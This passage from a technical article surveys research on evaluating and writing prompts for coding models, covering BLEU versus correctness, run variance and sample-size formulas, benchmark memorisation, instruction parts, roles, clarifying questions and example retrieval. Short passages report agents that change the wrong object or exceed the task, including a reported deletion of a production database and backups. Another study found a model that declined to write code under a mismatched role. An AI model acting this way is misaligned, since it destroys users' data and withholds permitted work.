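The wrong assertion has the highest BLEU because it differs from the reference in only one token. The correct assertion scores little more than half as high. The third assertion passes, but it would miss a bug that reports 13 free seats in a 10-seat room.

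Because of cases like the third, Wang and colleagues also counted how many real bugs and how many mutants the assertions caught. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate fault. About 18% of the assertions from EditAS, an older tool in their comparison, compiled, and nearly all of those passed, but none detected a bug.

Larger studies confirm that overlap is a poor guide to correctness. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) generated 1,024 random C programs that each compute a checksum. They had a Meta model translate the compiled programs back into a higher-level form and checked whether the checksum was still right. The correlation between overlap and correctness ranged from −0.13 to 0.35, depending on which overlap score was used and on the compiler settings. CodeBLEU, which adds comparisons of syntax and data flow, averaged 0.84 for correct translations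 of the unoptimised programs and 0.85 for incorrect ones.

*CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark of concurrent programs, found that some incorrect programs outscored correct ones on CodeBLEU. Correct programs still had the higher median, so the score is somewhat related to correctness. Chen and colleagues had already found in 2021 that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect HumanEval solutions overlap.

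Overlap scores are especially risky for comparing prompts because a worked example shows the model the project's style, which brings the output closer to the reference whether or not the code works better. This weakens the parts of Santana Junior and colleagues' comparison that rely on such scores.

### Differences between identical runs

A model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models in two agent programs at two temperatures. They ran each combination ten times on the same 500 tasks, for 60,000 task attempts in all. With nothing changed between runs, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. A single run that scores two or three points above another is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

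Setting the temperature to 0, which should make the model always pick its most probable token, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests still differ from run to run. At temperature 0, two attempts at the same Django issue began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched more widely and solved the issue.

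An average score can also stay steady while individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of an agent using the model GLM-5.1. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied. A developer who had changed the prompt between two such runs and compared the results task by task would have found several apparent improvements and regressions, even if the change had no effect. Comparing repeated runs of the original prompt shows how many of these differences to expect by chance.

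### How many tasks a comparison needs

For a paired comparison, let G be the number of tasks that only the new prompt solves and L the number that only the baseline solves. The difference in pass@1, with one run each, is

difference = (G − L) / N

A task that both prompts always pass, or always fail, adds to N but not to G or L, so it doesn't help show which prompt is better. Such tasks are common. In Han and colleagues' 3,920 pairs, 69.2% had identical outcomes with and without the procedure. These tasks still belong in N, because dropping them would inflate the difference. A developer should also keep some tasks that the baseline always passes, because a new prompt may fail on them.

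Now take 138 tasks, and suppose that 15% of them, about 21, change outcome between the two prompts. When the difference is small, its standard error depends almost entirely on that share:

standard error = √(0.15 / 138) ≈ 0.033

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.033 ≈ 0.065

The measured difference is therefore uncertain by about 6.5 points in either direction. If 14 of the 21 tasks improve and seven get worse, the new prompt is 5.1 points ahead. But 21 coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about 19% of the time, so the lead could easily be luck. A split of 16 to 5 would be much more convincing, because chance produces one at least that uneven less than 3% of the time. This coin-toss calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass/fail results.

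Detecting small gains takes far more tasks. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number needed. For small differences it comes to

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of tasks that change) / (gain)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. For a gain of 2.4 points,

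N = 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.024² ≈ 2,040

So a team needs about 2,000 tasks. With 138 tasks and the same power, the smallest gain it can detect is about 9.2 points. This fits the estimate in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) that detecting a 10-point effect takes 120 to 200 tasks.

The 15% is an assumption that a small pilot can replace with a measured figure. Wang (2025) studied more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and offers a rule of thumb that the share of tasks that change is roughly p × (1 − p), where p is the pass rate. A share of 15% fits a pass rate of about 82%. At a pass rate of 50%, the share rises to 25% and the margin with 138 tasks grows to 8.3 points.

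Pairing is worth the effort. If each prompt ran on its own set of 138 tasks, with a pass rate of 82%, the margin would be about 9 points instead of 6.5. Kotawala also warns against the common shortcut of taking the number of tasks from a calculator designed for two separate groups and scaling it down for pairing. In one example, three widely used formulas and tools gave 515 tasks this way, when the correct number was 1,028.

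Repeated runs can make up for some missing tasks. The variance of the average difference is

(task variance + run variance / m) / N

where task variance means real differences between tasks in how much the new prompt helps, and run variance means chance differences between runs. Repeats reduce only the second. In Sida Wang's example with HumanEval's 164 problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to count as significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many averaged runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

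Two prompts for one model are likely to behave similarly on most tasks, so much of the variation between them probably comes from chance. If chance accounts for 0.12 of the 0.15, running each prompt five times on each task would cut the variance to 0.03 + 0.12 / 5 = 0.054, and 735 tasks would be enough to detect the 2.4-point gain. That takes 3,675 runs per prompt instead of 2,040, so the team pays more for computing but needs far fewer tasks. Repeated runs would still not make a set of five tasks representative of the team's work.

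### Solutions the model has already seen

Public benchmarks offer hundreds of ready-made tasks, but a model's training data may have included their solutions. The model can then pass by reproducing a memorized solution, so its score may overstate its ability to solve new problems. Memorization also distorts comparisons between prompts. A memorized task tends to pass with either prompt, so it doesn't show which is better, and a prompt that names the repository may score higher only because the name helps the model reproduce the memorized fix.

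*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models for such memories of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each model received a task's identifier and a few fragments of the issue, without access to the repository, and human experts checked its answers for details that weren't in the prompt. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear evidence of leaked data, and for more than 18% the model could produce specifics of the patch or its tests.

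Some of this may be good guessing, since an issue's text often hints at where the fault is. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on repositories outside it. This gap is better evidence of memorisation than the 76% alone.

Chen, Yang and colleagues then disguised the repositories without changing what the code did. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions consistently (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), changed the order of definitions and rewrote the code near the fault. The table shows pass@1 in percent:

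| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell from 56.7% to 42.3% on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. The agents also did more work. On one Django issue, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguised ones, though it produced the same patch.

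Unfamiliar names could simply make code harder to follow, so the researchers repeated the test on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, which suggests that memorisation caused the earlier drop. The evidence isn't strong, however, because 110 tasks are too few to reliably detect a drop of the expected size. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on the older tasks, and a similar loss here would be only about four percentage points.

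Wang and colleagues found a more extreme case in test writing. TOGLL, a model fine-tuned to write assertions, caught 5,374 mutants when it completed tests from the generator EvoSuite, whose tests were also in its training data. After the researchers retrained it on other data, it caught nine. Most of the loss came from assertions that no longer compiled, so the original model had probably learned EvoSuite's patterns more than how to test.

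### Saturated and retired benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. HumanEval and MBPP, the two sets of short Python problems from 2021, are now saturated. Leading models passed 90% on HumanEval in 2024, so a better prompt could show a gain on at most 16 of its 164 problems. LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding recent programming-contest problems, has partly replaced them, and most attention has moved to work on whole repositories.

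SWE-bench Verified was the standard test for that work, but it has lost credibility, mainly because models have memorised solutions and some of its tests are faulty. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that OpenAI no longer reports results on it because of contamination. According to *Cross-Context Verification*, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model failed and attributed 59.4% of the failures to flaws in the tests.

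*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) points out that many issues in the original SWE-bench are older than the training cutoffs of several models, so those models may have seen them in training. Newer benchmarks such as SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench are meant to avoid this problem by continually adding recent issues. SWE-bench Pro is another successor, but Anthropic already screens it for memorised problems. *SWE Atlas* covers work beyond fixing issues, including refactoring, which changes how code is organised without changing what it does.

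*SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for code review, recommends testing each model only on changes that developers merged after the model's training data ends. A team can do the same with recent changes from its own private repository, which the model is even less likely to have seen in training and which resemble the work the prompt is for.

### The same request in different words

The disguised repositories also provide one of the few recent measurements of how rewording real issues affects performance. One model rewrote each issue, a second checked that no requirement was missing, and an engineer reviewed the result. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini scored the same as before, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash lost two points, a difference small enough to be chance. But DeepSeek took a third more actions, so the rewording did affect how it worked.

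These figures probably understate the risk for a team's own prompts. The scores are averages over three rewordings, which can hide differences between individual wordings. The models had also partly memorised the tasks, so their output may not have depended much on how an issue was phrased.

Older results outside programming were much less reassuring. Jarmak cites a 2023 study in which Sclar and colleagues changed the format of prompts for 53 tasks, mostly classification, without changing their meaning. Accuracy moved by a median of 7.5 points and by as much as 76. Mizrahi and colleagues found that changing the prompt template sometimes reversed which of two models looked better. Jarmak cautions against assuming that agents on long tasks vary by the same amount.

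Some of the larger effects reported for prompt wording in code tasks come from changes in meaning rather than style. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites Larbi and colleagues' finding that pass@1 fell by 20–40% when task descriptions were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. "Return how many seats are free" and "return the number of free seats" mean the same thing, but "return the free seats" could mean a number or a list. If a model returns a list when the user wanted a number, the failure comes from the ambiguity, not the style of the prompt.

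Automatic rewording can change a prompt's task as well as its wording. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) describes a method that replaces words with their neighbours in a map of word meanings, and notes that its settings don't reliably control how close the new sentence stays to the old one. Opposites such as "ascending" and "descending" often sit close together in such maps. *Code Roulette* (2025) found that typos, synonyms and paraphrases change the code a model writes, but it compared the structure of the programs without running them, and a different program may be just as correct.

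Even modest sensitivity to wording makes a result from one wording weak evidence. Suppose rewording a prompt shifts its true pass rate with a standard deviation of two points. The difference between two prompts, each tried in one wording, then has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, from wording alone. That is more than the 2.4-point gain in the earlier example, and running 2,000 tasks instead of 138 would not reduce it. Averaging three wordings of each prompt reduces it to about 1.6 points.

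How many prompts a team should test depends on what it wants to know. To choose between two specific prompts, it can test only those two. To claim that a technique such as adding a worked example helps, it should write several versions with the technique and several without, and check that the gain appears in most of them. If the team tries ten wordings and keeps the best, it should test the winner again on tasks it didn't use to choose it, because the highest of ten noisy scores usually overestimates how well that prompt works.

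## Writing the instruction

Before a team can compare two prompts, someone has to write them. Consider a request of the kind developers type every day, aimed at the booking code from the running example:

```
Add cancellations to the booking code.
```

A coding agent can start work from this instruction, but many different programs would satisfy it. The instruction doesn't specify whether customers cancel a whole booking or only some seats, how to handle inconsistent numbers, or which files the agent may change. Each part of an instruction settles some of these points, and researchers have measured how much most of the parts help.

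### The goal

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and reporting on access logs, and wrote each in seven versions. One version was complete. In the others the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs:

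| Version | Completed the task (%) | Kept to the constraints (%) | Did both (%) | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 126,000 |
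| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138,000 |

The success rates without a stated goal are lower than they would be in practice, because nobody answered when an agent stopped to ask a question, and its task usually stayed unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised the rate from 12.5% to 36.6%, which is still less than half the rate with complete instructions.

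For a bug fix, the most useful information to include may be a description of the failure. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed one to three kinds of information from real GitHub issues, and the success rate of an open model, Seed OSS 36B, dropped from 43.8% to 23.7%. They used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each kind of information mattered. Error details, such as a stack trace, scored 0.18, guidance on the implementation 0.10 and the expected behavior 0.06. The margins of error overlap, so the order is tentative, but it makes sense because an agent can use a stack trace to work out where to look.

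The cancellation request is for a new feature, so it needs a goal: "Let customers give back some or all of their booked seats, so that those seats can be booked again." Without this sentence, the agent might delete whole bookings, or mark them as cancelled while the seats stay blocked.

### The signature and other interfaces

A function's signature gives its name, its parameters and often the type of its result. In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025) compared adding the signature to a prompt with adding two input-output examples, a list of available packages, a role or a request to think step by step. Their dataset, CodePromptEval, pairs descriptions of 221 Python functions in open-source projects with every combination of these five additions, including none, which gives 32 prompts per function and 7,072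 in all. The researchers ran every prompt three times on each of three models from 2024. Averaged over all the prompts, GPT-4o passed the tests on 52.2% of attempts, Llama 3 70B on 50.5% and Mistral Small 22B on 46.9%.

The best prompt for GPT-4o combined the signature with the examples and had a pass@1 of 57.5%. The worst had only the request to think step by step and scored 47.1%. These are the extremes of 32 noisy scores, so the true gap is probably a little smaller. Khojah and colleagues tested every combination, so they could estimate the effect of each technique. The signature raised correctness for all three models, and the examples raised it for all but Mistral. The package list, the role and the step-by-step request had no significant effect on any of them. A prompt with all five techniques did worse than one with just the signature and examples.

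Each of these examples was a sentence of the form "If the input is X, then the output is Y" about the function the model had to write, and each pair of examples covered a typical case and an edge case. The examples therefore served as part of the specification, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of the usual worked examples, which show a model solved cases of other functions.

The signature seems to have helped mainly by making the code fit its surroundings, and less by improving its logic. Without it, models more often got the number or order of the arguments wrong, or missed that a function belonged to a class. With it, a larger share of the remaining failures came from functions that ran but returned the wrong result.

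Part of the benefit of including the requirements and interface in the prompt could come from how researchers test. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored much lower when the prompt left both out, partly because the tests rejected valid solutions with a different function signature. In a real project, the signature also has to match if other code already calls the function, but otherwise the model can choose it.

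A detail about the surrounding code can look correct and still mislead the model. Khojah and colleagues first introduced the package list with the words "The function uses the following packages". The models then used packages the function didn't need, because the list covered the whole class. The researchers reduced the problem by changing the text to say that the function had access to the packages but didn't necessarily use them.

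But among functions that passed, those from prompts with a signature or examples had more "code smells", which are signs of code that is hard to maintain. With examples alone, 71% of GPT-4o's functions lacked a descriptive docstring, compared with 22% when the prompt had the role, the package list and the step-by-step request instead. The two groups contain somewhat different functions, since some passed only with a signature or examples, but the researchers judged the difference too large for that to explain all of it. A team that wants docstrings can ask for them in the prompt.

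For the cancellation request, the interface is "Add `void cancel(int seats)` to `Room`", which specifies that the caller passes a number of seats, not a booking reference. Two cases specify the behavior: "After `book(3)` in a ten-seat room, `cancel(2)` leaves nine seats free, while `cancel(4)` throws an `IllegalArgumentException` and changes nothing." Without the `cancel(4)` case, a program could reasonably cancel only the three booked seats, or subtract four from three and report 11 free seats in a ten-seat room.

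### Constraints

Missing constraints are harder to notice than a missing goal. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents without stated constraints completed as many tasks as those with full instructions, but kept to the intended limits in only 4.7% of runs. A user who checked only the result would see nothing wrong. The figure doesn't measure carelessness, because the agents hadn't been told the rules and the benchmark deliberately offered tools that broke them.

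In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in operations work, such as deleting old branches and rolling back releases. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 requests, varying how clearly the request stated the action, how precisely it named the target and how far the damage from a mistake could spread. Claude Code, the Codex agent and OpenCode ran them without asking for confirmation. The agents changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model.

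Most of the 32 versions were vague on purpose, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary requests. The comparison between versions is more useful, because the files and tools stayed the same. A vague target, such as "the old one", was the main reason agents changed the wrong object. Hints that a mistake would affect shared or production systems barely made them more cautious. Ji and colleagues also describe a 2026 incident in which an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS.

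A constraint should therefore name the exact branch, folder or environment. If a mistake would be irreversible, withholding access as well is safer, because a prompt can't block a command. The cancellation request is less risky, and "Change only `Room.java` and `RoomTest.java`" is enough to stop the agent from redesigning the booking database.

### Output format

Models often get the format right even when the prompt doesn't specify it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including explaining code, and left different ones out of the prompts. They counted a missing requirement as met if the output satisfied it at least 98% of the time. On average, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini met 41.1% of the missing requirements. The models met 70.7% of those about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of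 those that applied under certain conditions.

A developer should therefore usually prioritize exceptions over format. Format takes priority mainly when another program reads the output. If a tool pastes the model's reply to the missing-assertion prompt straight into a test file, a friendly sentence before the assertion breaks the build, so "Reply with the assertion only, on one line" is worth including.

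Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) recommends dividing system prompts into labelled sections, but adds that exact formatting is probably becoming less important as models improve. It gives no measurements, and small changes in layout had large effects on some older models.

A coding agent's output is mostly edited files, so the instruction has to define when the work is finished. With a sentence about tests, the cancellation request becomes:

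```
Let customers give back some or all of their booked seats, so that
those seats are free again. Add void cancel(int seats) to Room. After
book(3) in a ten-seat room, cancel(2) leaves nine seats free, while
cancel(4) throws an IllegalArgumentException and changes nothing.
Change only Room.java and RoomTest.java. Add tests for both cases, and
run all the Room tests before finishing.
```

The last sentence specifies whether tests are part of the job and whether the agent has to run them. The request leaves out variable names, comments and how to store the count because the agent can follow the existing code.

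### Role

Many prompts begin with a role, such as "You are an expert Java developer". The evidence that this makes code more correct is weak. Khojah and colleagues found no significant effect on correctness and a small improvement in code quality. The role they tested described a developer who follows best practices for maintainable code, so the improvement may have come from the mention of maintainability, which a prompt can include without a role.

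*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested roles on newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus were given 12 coding tasks with no role, one of two engineer roles or a research librarian role, and each combination was run five times. The minimalist engineer role shortened Opus's output by 30% and the thorough one lengthened it, but neither improved correctness. The librarian role lowered Opus's average correctness from 0.92 to 0.67. Opus wrote no code in 12 of 60 librarian responses and included an in-character disclaimer in 55. GPT-5.5 did neither. The librarian analysis covers only 12 tasks and wasn't part of the study's registered plan, but it shows that a mismatched role can substantially reduce correctness.

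Research on personas outside programming has had mixed results. *mimeo* (2026) summarises one study in which 162 personas did not reliably improve accuracy, and another, with nine models and 27 tasks, in which expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference. *Principled Personas* (2025) notes that most earlier work didn't separate the relevant parts of a persona from the irrelevant ones. A role can still be a quick way to set the length or tone of an answer, but for correctness it is better to use those words to describe an edge case.

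### Asking and guessing

The cancellation request still lacks a rule for negative numbers. The simplest version of `cancel` subtracts its argument from the number of booked seats, so `cancel(-2)` would book two more. Such a rule is a conditional requirement, the kind that models least often infer when the request omits it.

An agent that notices such a gap can ask about it, but agents seldom do so unprompted. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaced 500 GitHub issues with short summaries and gave a simulated user the full text. The models didn't ask questions unless the prompt told them to. Requiring questions raised success by up to 74% relative to working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its score on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%.

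Agents are also bad at asking for clarification. *ClarEval* (2026) describes three common failures: they assume a meaning without saying so, ask something too general to help ("Can you provide more details?"), or invent a constraint, such as the data already being sorted.

The timing of questions matters too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. A second model played the client and knew the full requirements. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the finished software passed every test:

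| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Only the incomplete request | 6 | 5 |
| Answers to questions asked while coding | 26 | 13 |
| Answers to questions asked before coding | 49 | 39 |
| The complete requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

Li and colleagues suggest that agents that ask questions while coding confuse their earlier assumptions with the new answers. But agents that asked before coding still did worse than agents given the complete requirements. Across nine models, they typically stopped asking when the client had fully explained only 34–54% of the hidden requirements. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 67% of the tasks. A developer who already knows the requirements should write them down instead of waiting for questions.

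Some gaps in an instruction become visible only after the agent has explored the code or data. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five pieces of information in each task, most of which an agent would notice were missing only when it reached the relevant code or data. On software tasks, four leading models solved 67–85% with full information but 1–9% when they had to decide what to ask, even with three attempts. The lower scores were partly because an agent had to close every gap to pass, and the agents identified only 24–36% of them. On database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

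This seems to conflict with the advantage of asking early, but Li and colleagues' agents could also inspect the project before they asked. Both results support having the agent read the code, then ask its questions, then edit. A prompt can request this: "Read the booking code first. Before you edit anything, ask me about any choice that the code doesn't settle and that would change how the program behaves."

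The wording matters because it limits the number of questions. *CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar filter automatically, keeping only questions whose answers would change what the code does. With all four agents, it selected questions better than the other methods tested. Users also have to be able to answer the questions. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that users can usually describe behavior they have observed, but not the internal state of a cache. They trained a small model that asked an average of 3.0 questions per issue and led to as many solved issues as GPT-5, which asked 5.1.

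An agent saves time on average by asking a question instead of guessing if p × R is greater than Q, where p is the chance that it guesses wrong, R is the time needed to repair the mistake and Q is the time needed to answer. If an answer takes two minutes and a repair takes 30, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above about 7%. It should guess when the code already suggests an answer or a mistake is trivial to fix, as with a variable name. It should almost always ask before it deletes anything permanently. Users can't count on agents to ask, however, because agents rarely asked about missing constraints in Huang and colleagues' tests.

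### What to leave to the model's judgement

Writing a rule for every requirement can overload a model, and many of the rules are unnecessary. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from developers' published prompts, and the models guessed 65.2% of these when the prompt left them out.

Anthropic's advice on writing instructions has changed. In its 2025 guide, the company told developers to start with a minimal prompt and the best available model, then add instructions and examples to address the failures they saw. It warned against both rigid step-by-step logic and vague guidance. It also "strongly" advised giving examples, and recommended a few varied, typical ones instead of a long list of edge cases.

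In July 2026 the company cut its own prompt. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), written by Thariq Shihipar, it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Shihipar and a colleague, Cat Wu, explained the changes in an interview with the software developer Simon Willison, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). The cuts fall into five groups:

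| What Anthropic cut | Why | What it uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of how to use tools | They kept newer models too close to the examples | Tools whose parameters make their use clear |
| Prohibitions | They clashed with users' requests and with skills | More background and fewer hard limits |
| Rules that hold only most of the time | Models might follow them in the exceptions too | Wording that is true in every case |
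| Repeated instructions about tools | Newer models don't need the repetition | One copy, in the tool's description |
| Detailed guidance on code review and verification | Many requests don't need it | Skills that the agent loads when needed |

The last row shows that Anthropic moved part of the text instead of deleting it. An agent still receives the code-review instructions when it reviews code, but not when it fixes a spelling mistake.

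The rule about comments had several of these faults. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. This prevented many bad comments by earlier models, but it was wrong for unusually complex code and for users who wanted documentation. In its records of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found single requests containing both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could usually work out what the user meant, but resolving the conflict took effort. The new prompt tells Claude to write code that reads like the code around it, and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

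Wu's example of a mostly true rule was an instruction to always verify changes to a user interface. It makes sense for a new page, but not when a user wants one label changed quickly. The team rewrote it to explain that testing the server alone often can't show what the user will experience, and to ask Claude to run the app after larger changes. Wu wasn't satisfied with that version either, because it doesn't define a large change. She advised looking for ways a well-meaning person could misread an instruction.

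Claude Code now uses the shorter system prompt only for the newest models and keeps the full version for older ones. Willison observed that relying on a model's judgement stops working for anyone who runs cheaper models on simpler tasks. A team that switches between models may therefore need more than one prompt.

All the evidence for the cut comes from Anthropic, which published neither the scores nor the number of tasks. It could therefore have found "no measurable loss" because its tests were too small to detect a real one. Wu told Willison that the team didn't have "complete confidence" when judging whether a change to the prompt improved results. The team's main tests give Claude a complete description of the task and the full codebase, so they are weaker evidence of how it handles vague requests. Anthropic also reported no separate results for the five kinds of cut, so it is unclear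 whether removing the examples helped, as Shihipar believes, or merely did no harm.

A model may also stop meeting an unstated requirement when it is updated. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that requirements missing from the prompt were almost twice as likely to see a large drop in compliance as those it stated. A team that deletes a rule should therefore keep a test for the behavior and run it with each new model.

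The advice against examples does not apply to every prompt. Anthropic was writing a general prompt for millions of unpredictable requests, where an example can push the model toward one kind of solution. For a team that wants every assertion in the same form, an example is useful because it narrows the range of answers.

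## Choosing the worked examples

In a project with a few thousand tests, any of them could serve as a worked example when a model writes the next assertion. A developer can put the same two or three in every prompt, or have a program look up the most similar solved cases for each request. Using similar examples produced some of the largest gains in early research on prompting for code. But most of that research only compared the output with a reference text, and a 2026 study that ran the generated code found that examples can also make it much worse.

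### Looking up similar cases

The lookup usually starts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The program embeds every solved case once, stores the vectors, and embeds each new case as it arrives. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the unfinished seat-booking test has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the pool contains three solved tests.

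The program ranks them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. All the vectors in this example have length 1, so the similarity equals q · d. For the first solved test, the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

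| Solved test | Vector | Similarity to the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the free spaces in a car park after two cars enter | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Counts the items in a cart after a customer removes one | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Checks the name of a room | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

The program keeps the k most similar cases. With k = 2, it drops the test of the room's name, which shares a subject with the new test but doesn't count anything. It then puts the cart test first and the car park test last, directly before the new test, because that order did slightly better in early experiments.

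The last step is to fit the examples into the token budget. If the limit for the prompt and answer together is 600 tokens, and the instruction and new test take 200 and the answer needs 50, 350 are left for examples. Two examples of 180 and 140 tokens fit, but a third of 120 doesn't. The program should leave out the third example rather than truncate it, since a truncated example may show the model an unfinished test.

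*PERC* (2024), a paper on finding examples for less common programming languages, writes the selection in one line:

E = top-k over (t, c) in P of sim(ψ(t_q), ψ(t))

P is the pool, in which each case pairs a description t with its code c. ψ is the embedding model, t_q is the new description and E is the set of chosen examples. This version compares descriptions because someone who asks for a new function has no code to compare yet. *PERC* also describes two methods in which the model first writes a draft of the code. The program then either compares the draft with the code in the pool or embeds the description and the draft together. A bad draft could lead to bad examples. Assertion generation needs no draft, because the new case already includes a test with a gap where the assertion goes.

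### Matching words instead of vectors

The main alternative to embeddings is BM25, a keyword formula from search engines. It adds up a score for each word w of the new case q that also occurs in a solved case d:

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / average length))

f is the number of times w occurs in d, |d| is the length of d, and k₁ and b are constants, often 1.5 and 0.75. IDF(w) is a weight that is higher for rarer words. In a common version it equals ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of cases in the pool and n is the number that contain w.

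Suppose a pool has 1,000 tests, of which 12 contain `room` and 900 contain `new`. The weight of `room` is then about 4.4 and the weight of `new` about 0.1, so sharing `room` counts roughly 40 times as much as sharing `new`. Each repeat of a word adds less than the one before. In a test of average length, the first occurrence adds the word's full weight and the second adds 43% of that weight.

BM25 works well on code because developers reuse exact names, and a rare class name in two tests usually means both use the same part of a program. But it misses synonyms, such as `reserve` for `book`, and may miss matching parts of names unless the names are split first. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Summarizers* (2023), a study of how well the Codex model writes comments, removed Java's keywords and split names at capital letters and underscores. It then used the Jaccard coefficient, which is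 the number of words two pieces of code share divided by the number of different words across the two. Apart from numbers, the seat-booking test contains the words test, free, seats, after, booking, room and book. A test called `testFreeSeatsInEmptyRoom` that only creates a `Room` contains test, free, seats, in, empty and room. The two tests share four of nine different words, so their score is 0.44.

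### Early findings on selection, order and number

Nashid and colleagues tried both kinds of lookup with the Codex model in 2023. They had a pool of 150,523 solved tests for assertions. For JavaScript repairs, they searched only among fixes for the same type of error. The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the developer's version:

| Examples in the prompt | Assertions (%) | Repairs (%) |
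|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 27.33 |
| One random example | 44.41 | 28.54 |
| 8 random examples for assertions, 52 for repairs | 50.57 | 34.65 |
| 20 random examples for assertions, 60 of the same error type for repairs | 49.99 | 39.88 |
| Similar examples, found by embedding | 75.79 | 46.12 |
| Similar examples, found by BM25 | 76.55 | 51.72 |

Prompts with eight random example assertions scored only six points higher than prompts with one, and 20 examples were no better than eight. Replacing the random examples with ones similar to the task, six or seven per prompt on average, added another 26 points. Codex then beat the best fine-tuned models in the comparison, which scored 68.93% on assertions and 49.30% on repairs. Removing the written instruction from prompts with six similar assertions barely changed the score, from 76.55% to 76.53%, but on repairs it lowered the score by about two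 points.

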